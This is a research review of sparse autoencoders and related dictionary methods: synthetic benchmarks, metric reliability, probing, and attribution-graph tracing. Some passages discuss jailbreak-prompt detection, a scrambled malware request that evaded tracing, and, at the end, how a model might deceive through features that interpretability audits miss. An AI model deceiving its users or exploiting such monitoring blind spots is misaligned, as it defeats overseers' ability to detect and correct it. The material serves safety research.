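The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they think SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. They trained five types of SAE on 200 million samples each, with L0 from 15 to 45 and five runs at each setting.

Two scores measured recovery. The first, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity over the pairs. Because each feature can belong to only one pair, an SAE gains little from duplicate latents. The second treats each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to it in direction and calculates an F1 score by comparing when the two fire. MCC therefore tests the decoder's directions, while F1 mainly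 tests whether the encoder activates latents at the right times.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but had poor recovery scores. They pick the latent that best matches the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat the process on what is left, without using a separate encoder.

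To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and every type of SAE except Matching Pursuit explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its recovery scores fell, probably because a step-by-step search can fit almost anything when directions are crowded. By a rough calculation, a search that picks 25 of 4,096 random directions would explain about a quarter of an activation with 768 dimensions and about half of one with 256, without any learning.

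No type of SAE came close to perfect recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained supervised probes on labelled activations for the 4,096 most common features, and the probes had an average F1 of 0.974. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect these features, but the SAEs did not use all of it.

The gap between 0.88 and 0.974 probably overstates the SAEs' failure. A latent counts as firing whenever its strength is above zero, whereas each probe used the best of 499 thresholds. Some latents might score much better with a tuned threshold. The two averages also cover different sets of features, because each latent is scored on whichever feature it matches.

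### Which findings from language models reappear?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five results from SAEs on language models that their testbed reproduces:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well at detecting concepts despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do badly on other tests.
- SAE latents detect concepts less accurately than supervised probes.
- Allowing more active latents makes a latent miss fewer cases of its feature but fire wrongly more often.
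- JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs perform about equally well.

These matches are encouraging, because toy models with a handful of features could not have produced most of the comparisons. The pattern also held across changes in correlation strength, firing rates and hierarchy depth, with Matryoshka SAEs still leading on recovery and Matching Pursuit on reconstruction. But all five results were known before the testbed existed, and the matches are in rankings and trends rather than effect sizes. A more demanding test would be to find something new in SynthSAEBench and then look for it in a language model. The way Matching Pursuit exploits crowding is a good candidate, since the effect should be weaker in models with wider activations.

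The standard benchmark leaves out several of the phenomena that matter most in large dictionaries. Feature splitting and the levelling-off of reconstruction error only become visible across several dictionary sizes, but its recommended setup uses only one. Apparently dead latents do appear at low L0 in BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs. These latents fired occasionally, but too rarely to show up in a sample of a million. Similarly, some "dead" latents for Claude 3 Sonnet may be working latents for very rare things.

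### How far the testbed reaches

The rarest features in SynthSAEBench fire about once in 2,000 samples. In the 34M dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent if it appeared about once in 12 million tokens, which is some 6,000 times rarer. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts a feature's firings and the second a word's appearances, but the gap is large enough to change the problem. In 200 million samples, even the rarest synthetic feature fires about 100,000 times, so an SAE can have too few latents but is unlikely to have too few examples.

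The toolkit could include rarer features, but generating enough data would take longer. It generates about 300,000 samples per second with 16,384 features, but only 7,000 with a million. At the slower rate, a feature that fires once in 12 million samples would take about 20 days on one GPU to appear a thousand times.

All the features are also straight directions, so the testbed contains no circles or other manifolds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this limit and warn of "unknown unknowns", meaning phenomena in real networks that nobody has thought to include in a synthetic one. They call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of straight directions, which is true by construction here. If an SAE fails here, we have little reason to expect it to succeed on a language model, where the assumption may be false.

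The argument works only if the testbed is no harder than a language model in other ways, but it may be harder because its features are more crowded. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that ten trillion features in a model with 6,000 dimensions would be less crowded than the testbed's 16,384 features. An SAE that fails on the testbed because of crowding might therefore do better on a large model. Some failure is also unavoidable because the shortage of latents leads to hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and say that the goal is to find training methods that recover clean features anyway.

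They also conclude that the bottleneck is the SAE and its training rather than the assumption of straight features, which goes further than the evidence. Their results show that SAEs can fail even without curved features, but in a language model, curved features could easily be a problem too.

An SAE's success on a synthetic testbed would be weaker evidence about language models than its failure. A perfect score would show that the SAE copes with the difficulties its testers included, at the strengths they chose, but not that it copes with those they left out. For example, SAEs scored perfectly on toy models with independent features, but showed absorption once someone made one feature depend on another. A failure can matter for language models if they share just one of the difficulties that cause it.

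### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

SAEs failed much more dramatically on a simpler testbed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave every SAE the right settings from the start, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

In the first version, all features fired equally often, on one sample in 160. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only three of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A BatchTopK SAE with the right L0 had recovered every feature in the five-feature toy model of *Sparse but Wrong*, but that success did not carry over to a larger number of features.

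Crowding probably accounts for part of the difference. When 20 features are active in only 100 dimensions, their overlap adds noise of about half a typical feature's strength to the reading along any one direction. Even with an encoder that used the true directions, dozens of absent features would therefore look as strong as the ones present. In SynthSAEBench, the noise is a little over a fifth of a typical feature's strength. The more crowded problem was still solvable, since TopK succeeded on it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK leaves less room for alternative solutions because it fixes the number of active latents on every input, but they did not test this explanation.

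In the second version, the most common feature appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000, a much longer tail than in SynthSAEBench. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance could not be used to tell that TopK had found around five times as many features as the others.

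An SAE that found features strictly in order of frequency would cover about 55% of all firings with the most common 8% of features, and nearly 99% with the most common 43%. TopK could therefore lack more than half of the features and still have a latent for almost every firing.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four types on SynthSAEBench. TopK again recovered features best, with a score of 0.64 at an L0 of 20, and Matryoshka came last with 0.31. This contradicts the ranking by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who put Matryoshka first but did not include an ordinary TopK SAE. The two groups used different recovery scores, and their training settings probably differed too. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a special loss term to revive dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs. Until someone trains all the types under the same conditions, we won't know which is best, even on SynthSAEBench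 data.

### Random parts in SAEs for real models

Korznikov and colleagues could not count recovered features in language models, so they tested whether an SAE that had learned hardly any would still score well on the usual metrics. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts fixed at or near random values. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, and the SAE learns only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents fire. A soft-frozen decoder can change, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

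The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160. The probing column shows how accurately a single latent identifies a concept such as a text's language, where guessing would give 0.5. The editing column shows how well an edit changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts about it.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
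|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model also described the soft-frozen SAE's latents almost as well as the trained SAE's, with scores of 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests is not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

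That conclusion is sound, but their statement that the baselines "match" trained SAEs overstates how well the baselines perform. Among the baselines, the frozen decoder does best at probing and the soft-frozen one does best at editing, so no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. In 30 comparisons with frozen variants across models and layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 and were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

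The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A latent that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. This is higher than the average similarity of 0.465 to the true directions for the SAE tested on the Sparse Transformer. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 0.8 of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this calculation only rules out latents that point exactly at the feature. A latent that points partly towards it may be enough for these tests.

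On Gemma-2-2B, frozen TopK baselines also scored close to the trained TopK SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setup. But they mainly argue that these scores can't show whether an SAE has found the features, so the scores also can't show whether TopK's advantage has disappeared.

### Which scores track the truth?

SynthSAEBench makes it possible to check the scores themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six from SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs on language models. He built synthetic versions of three of them and applied them to 35 SAEs whose true recovery he could measure:

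- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier for a concept using only a few latents, and measures its accuracy.
- **Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP)** switches off the latents most important for one class, such as one profession, and measures whether the classifier for that class suffers more than the classifiers for related classes.
- **Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, such as one between profession and gender. It then measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents for the misleading attribute are off.

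The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the SAEs agreed with their ranking by MCC. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and −1 means a reversed ranking. The three columns use 1, 4 and 16 latents for probing, and 10, 100 and 500 for the other two scores.

| Score | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combined concepts | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
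| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked recovery reasonably well. TPP scores had no relation to recovery at the standard setting of 10 latents. SCR looks acceptable at 10 latents, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin tested, built from the true directions and firings. With 500 latents, SCR tended to give better SAEs lower scores.

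Tests on Gemma-2-2B gave similar results. TPP and SCR scores with 500 latents both fell as training progressed, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. Chanin recommends abandoning both metrics. The most reliable metric was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. When he repeated it on the same SAE with different random seeds, the scores varied by only about 0.2%.

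Even a score that tracks recovery may not separate good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Small differences on real models are also hard to interpret. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka variants, using three training runs of each, only seven of 34 scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance would explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

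In one of his simplest experiments, he shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent had another latent's direction. The sparse probing score stayed at 0.86 and the score for written descriptions at 0.79, because both tests depend only on when latents fire. The editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. This helps explain why SAEs with random, frozen decoders did well at probing, since they still had a trained encoder. A frozen encoder is a more meaningful baseline for probing, and it had the lowest probing score in the table from *Sanity Checks*.

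Chanin's audit also relies on a small system for its ground truth, a synthetic testbed that he helped to build, and a different testbed might support different scores. Across three variants of SynthSAEBench, the agreement between SCR and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so these figures are imprecise, but they give little confidence that one synthetic dataset can show whether a score is reliable for language models. Chanin could not use synthetic data to check the tests of written descriptions and of editing, because those tests need real text or a real language model.

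A score can also work on small models and stop working on larger ones. Bricken and colleagues found that the quality of written descriptions clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from one with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a visible gap in Pythia-70M too, but a much narrower one in Pythia-6.9B. Someone who validated the score only on the small models would have concluded that it was a good check for learned features.

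### Small networks that learned their own features

Every feature in synthetic activations is known because researchers construct the activations instead of training a network to produce them. A small trained network is more realistic but can still be hard to understand. Before turning to language models, Anthropic's interpretability team tried dictionary learning on networks that recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. These networks had one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons each, and the team had expected them to be easier than language models, according to its preliminary notes from January 2024.

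The latents often looked sensible. Several responded to different ways of drawing the same digit, and a latent for 0 made the network more likely to answer 0. The team found no latents for parts of digits, such as loops or edges. They suspected that the networks match each image against a set of templates.

But they could not tell whether the templates were the networks' true features or just groups of similar images. They found no "elbow" in the reconstruction error, the point they had hoped to see where adding latents suddenly stops helping because the dictionary has found everything. To get a low error, they needed either many active latents per image or about as many latents as images in the dataset. The second outcome is close to what Dorrell's later theory predicts for an unlimited dictionary. It would also happen if the networks had no crisp features, a possibility the team left open.

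SynthSAEBench could help interpret this result because its true number of features is known. Training dictionaries on it with fewer and more than 16,384 latents would show whether an elbow appears in that case. If it doesn't, the absence of an elbow in MNIST networks or language models is little evidence about whether they have a true number of features.

The chess and Othello models learn their own features, but researchers know some of the features to look for. Karvonen and colleagues found latents for game properties of varying complexity, including a knight on f3, a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, and a move that blocks a check by creating a pin. Many other latents tracked surface properties, such as particular characters in the list of moves.

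They also used the board games to develop a training method called *p*-annealing. It replaces the penalty on each latent's strength f with a penalty on fᵖ, and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active latents. The method did about as well as Gated SAEs, which take more compute to train, on both the usual scores and the new board-based ones. The blue square example suggests a possible drawback, which is that lowering p increases the reward for merging simple features. The penalty for two separate latents is 2λ at any p, but the penalty for the combined latent falls from 1.41λ at p = 1 to 1.07λ at p = 0.2.

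SAEs also found much more of the game's structure in trained board-game transformers than in ones with random weights. In language models, the same comparison often shows no clear difference. *Automated Interpretability Metrics* suggests that the results differ because of the data. Most words and topics are rare in text, so language is sparse before any network processes it, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. Useful chess concepts are not necessarily rare in the same way.

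The two checks also measured different things. The board-game study compared latents with facts about where the pieces are. The input is only a list of moves, so a network has to learn to work out these positions, and one with random weights has not. The language study tested whether latents were easy to describe, and latents that respond to a single word are easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything.

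## What is lost when incomplete dictionaries are used on large models?

Researchers can't count the features a dictionary misses in a language model, but they can test whether the dictionary helps with a task that already has other methods, such as detecting a concept from the model's activations. The usual method is a linear probe, which had already done better than SAE latents on SynthSAEBench.

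In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on SAE latents with probes trained on raw activations from Gemma 2 9B. They used 113 datasets of labelled text, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For the SAE probes, they trained a classifier on only the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. The probes on raw activations ranged from logistic regression to small neural networks.

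Trying many SAE settings and reporting the one with the best test score will make SAEs look good by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing among several methods on validation data, as a practitioner would, and then measuring only the chosen method on test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

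The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when the data were poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents is less likely to overfit. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as one in twenty, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average advantage in any of these conditions.

They also often did worse than logistic regression when the test text differed from the training text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a random "yes" example scores higher than a random "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase. As with absorbed latents, a reader could not predict this exception from the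 label "mentions of living rooms".

A 2024 note from Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the competing probes a good way to use the whole text, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

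These results don't measure how many features the dictionaries lack. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true features might offer only a small advantage over ordinary probes, and suggest repeating the comparison on board-game models, where researchers know some of the features. If the known features also did not outperform probes there, performing worse than a probe would be weak evidence against a dictionary.

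### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

A 2025 report by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind gives more direct evidence of lost information. They wanted to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests that used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks not in the training set. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

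A linear probe on the raw activations scored above 0.999 even on unfamiliar prompts. Single latents did much worse, although the best one came close in some settings after the team trained the SAEs further on chat data. Probes using several latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team predicted for a good SAE.

A probe with only a few latents might fail because it has too few inputs, so Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's whole reconstruction. These scored 0.0018 lower than probes on the raw activations on familiar test prompts, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. If these are differences in AUC, the raw-activation probe wrongly ranked at most about one in a thousand pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on the unfamiliar set, and the reconstruction probe about one in twenty. A test on familiar prompts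 alone would have missed almost all of this loss.

Missing directions are one possible cause, which would fit the improvement from chat data, since features specific to chat would have been rare in the SAEs' original training text. But the team also considered that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that SAEs may learn the relevant concepts badly, and that they may represent misleading cues just as well as useful ones. The team guessed that several of these causes were involved.

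After this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, while keeping SAEs as one of its tools.

### Where a traced computation stops

Incomplete dictionaries cause a different problem when researchers try to trace how a model reached an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model of October 2024, had 30 million latents and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

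In a smaller model with 18 layers, a transcoder with 10 million latents had an error of about 11.5%. When it took the place of all the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. (The test left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident.)

A replacement that agrees with the original model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the missing part of every MLP output and keep the original model's attention patterns fixed, so that the output matches the original exactly. They draw the result as an attribution graph, in which links show how strongly each active latent affects later latents and the answer. The added parts appear as error nodes, which have outgoing links but no incoming ones, so the trace stops when it reaches them. As with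 an SAE's error, an error node may contain missing features, the transcoder's mistakes, or both.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph the error nodes account for. The completeness score is the share of the input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt. The table gives the scores for one example prompt and average path lengths for another prompt.

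| | Completeness | Replacement | Links from prompt to answer (another prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The two methods have almost equal completeness but very different replacement scores, probably because losses multiply along a path. If 80% of the influence survives each link, about 60% survives 2.3 links, while at 78% per link, about 40% survives 3.7 links. Both results are close to the measured scores, though this is only a rough check because the path lengths come from a different prompt. A one-layer model has no long chains of MLPs, so an error that looks tolerable there could remove most of the explanation in a deep model.

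When a user asked Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They note that a transcoder is likely to do badly on text so unlike its training data.

Feature splitting also makes the graphs harder to use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that fired on all of them. Latents became less general as the transcoders grew. The researchers therefore group related latents by hand, which takes time and probably loses information.

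Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimated, by their own judgement, that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even in the successful cases, the published findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanism. Not every failure comes from a missing latent. For example, when Haiku correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph led back to the letter B but didn't show why Haiku chose it, because that step depended on attention, which the method doesn't explain.

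### Features spread over several layers

The transcoder writes to many layers because a model may build one feature in several of them. Each MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so two neighbouring MLPs can work almost like two halves of one wider MLP, except the second also receives the first one's output. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) describe in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* how features could be in superposition across both MLPs, which is called cross-layer superposition.

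Suppose three MLPs write a feature in the same direction with strengths 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the feature is present on a fraction p of tokens, and λ is 0.4. Under the earlier formula, a latent for the feature is worth 0.09p, 0.01p and 0 in separate dictionaries for the three outputs. The second and third dictionaries may therefore not learn the feature. In the residual stream after the third MLP, the feature has strength 1, so a latent for it is worth 0.64p. This is partly why Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet on the residual stream. An SAE trained halfway through the model still misses anything that later layers add.

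A one-layer transformer has only one MLP, so it cannot spread a feature over several. Synthetic activations, such as those in SynthSAEBench, have no layers. A method can therefore get a perfect score on either testbed without being tested on features spread over several MLPs. A useful test would need at least two MLPs and a feature that its builder divided between them.

It is unclear how common cross-layer superposition is in real models. The 2024 study trained a crosscoder, a dictionary that reads and reconstructs several layers together, on an 18-layer model. Most latents were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it, often fading gradually. Cross-layer superposition would produce this pattern, but so would one layer producing a feature and the next amplifying it.

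*fmxcoders* (2026) concludes that standard crosscoders largely fail to recover cross-layer features. Their decoder weights are spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively determine whether a latent fires. The weights alone are therefore poor evidence that a latent combines information from many layers.

Cross-layer latents can also make a computation look simpler than it is. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, separate transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen latents in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder moved them all to layer 1. The separate transcoders also had Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph omits this interaction.

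### Tracing with neurons

Researchers can avoid dictionary errors by tracing the model's own neurons, which reproduce the MLP output exactly. Arora, Wu and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Their main test was grammatical agreement, such as preferring "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on that preference, kept the highest-ranked ones and set all the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons preserved almost the whole preference, and setting only those 200 to their averages removed almost all of it. Circuits made of neurons were therefore about as small as circuits made of SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had often used the numbers in the MLP's output, where the final matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits made of those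 numbers were about 100 times larger.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the answer by changing those neurons. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the grouping and description of neurons, notes that the Llama circuits closely resemble those from Anthropic's graphs. In both, the model first recalls the state and then its capital. Because different models and methods agree, the two steps are unlikely to be a product of one dictionary.

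Using neurons avoids reconstruction error, but the result is still hard to interpret, since understanding one grammar rule involves interpreting 200 neurons that may each mix unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder latents scored much better than neurons on automated interpretability tests. This is compatible with the grammar result, because the grammar test measured how few units were enough to control the answer, not how easily a person could understand them.

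### Finding what nobody was looking for

Probes need labelled examples, so they can only find concepts that someone has already thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend SAEs on this basis in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They accept that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argue that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown ones. This distinction explains the probing results well, because the labels gave the probes information that the SAEs never had in training.

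The DeepMind team made one such discovery while preparing its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then realised that only their harmless examples included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which means the winning linear probe had benefited from the SAE.

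Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text but often disagreed with the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the labels turned out to be wrong (25%, by a majority vote of three language models). But they later found that logistic regression picked out many of the same sentences, so the SAE had helped them notice the problem but wasn't necessary for finding it.

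The Haiku study's finding about rhyming is harder to attribute to a simple baseline. After a line ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. Suppressing those latents and activating one for "green" changed the probabilities for the next line's last word, but only when the intervention was made at the line break.

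An attribution graph can also be useful when nobody understands every node in it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* describes a classifier that uses the structure of the attribution graph for a step of written reasoning to predict whether that step is wrong. The paper reports that the structure is highly predictive, but that errors in different kinds of task produce different patterns. A classifier trained on one kind of task may therefore not work on another.

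### When no latent fires

Researchers can confirm a positive finding from an incomplete dictionary by testing it on the original model. In the Haiku study, the graph suggested that when Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first identifies Texas and then answers Austin. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered Sacramento. This intervention was good evidence that the state was an intermediate step, however many features the transcoder had missed.

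These tests have limits. Ameisen and colleagues usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect, and they often change whole groups of latents at once. The method also holds activations fixed in a way that makes some effects on other latents necessarily agree with the graph. The Haiku study therefore gives most weight to changes in the model's output.

Negative findings can't be tested in a comparable way. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked latents for the words Haiku planned, and the graphs don't show which.

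Failing to find a concept is stronger evidence that the model lacks it when the search misses fewer of the concepts that are there. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model represents some concept, and that the search has no false positives. If the search finds 99% of the concepts that are there, finding nothing lowers the chance that the model represents the concept to 1%. If it finds 60%, roughly the share of London boroughs with a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, the chance falls only to 29%. For a concept so rare that the dictionary would almost never include it, the chance stays at about 50%.

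This matters for anyone who uses latents to audit a model before release. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking in Sonnet, but warned against reading too much into their existence, because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. An auditor would have to find out when such a latent fires and whether it changes what the model does. Even if no deception latent fires, the model may be deceiving someone through a feature that the dictionary lacks, or in a context where, unknown to the auditor, the latent fails to fire. The scrambled malware request suggests that this risk is highest on unusual inputs, which an attacker would be likely to try.

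An auditor could estimate how often the search succeeds by running it on similar concepts that the model clearly has. This is possible for boroughs because a complete list exists and the model can recite it, but no complete list exists of the ways a model might deceive its users.
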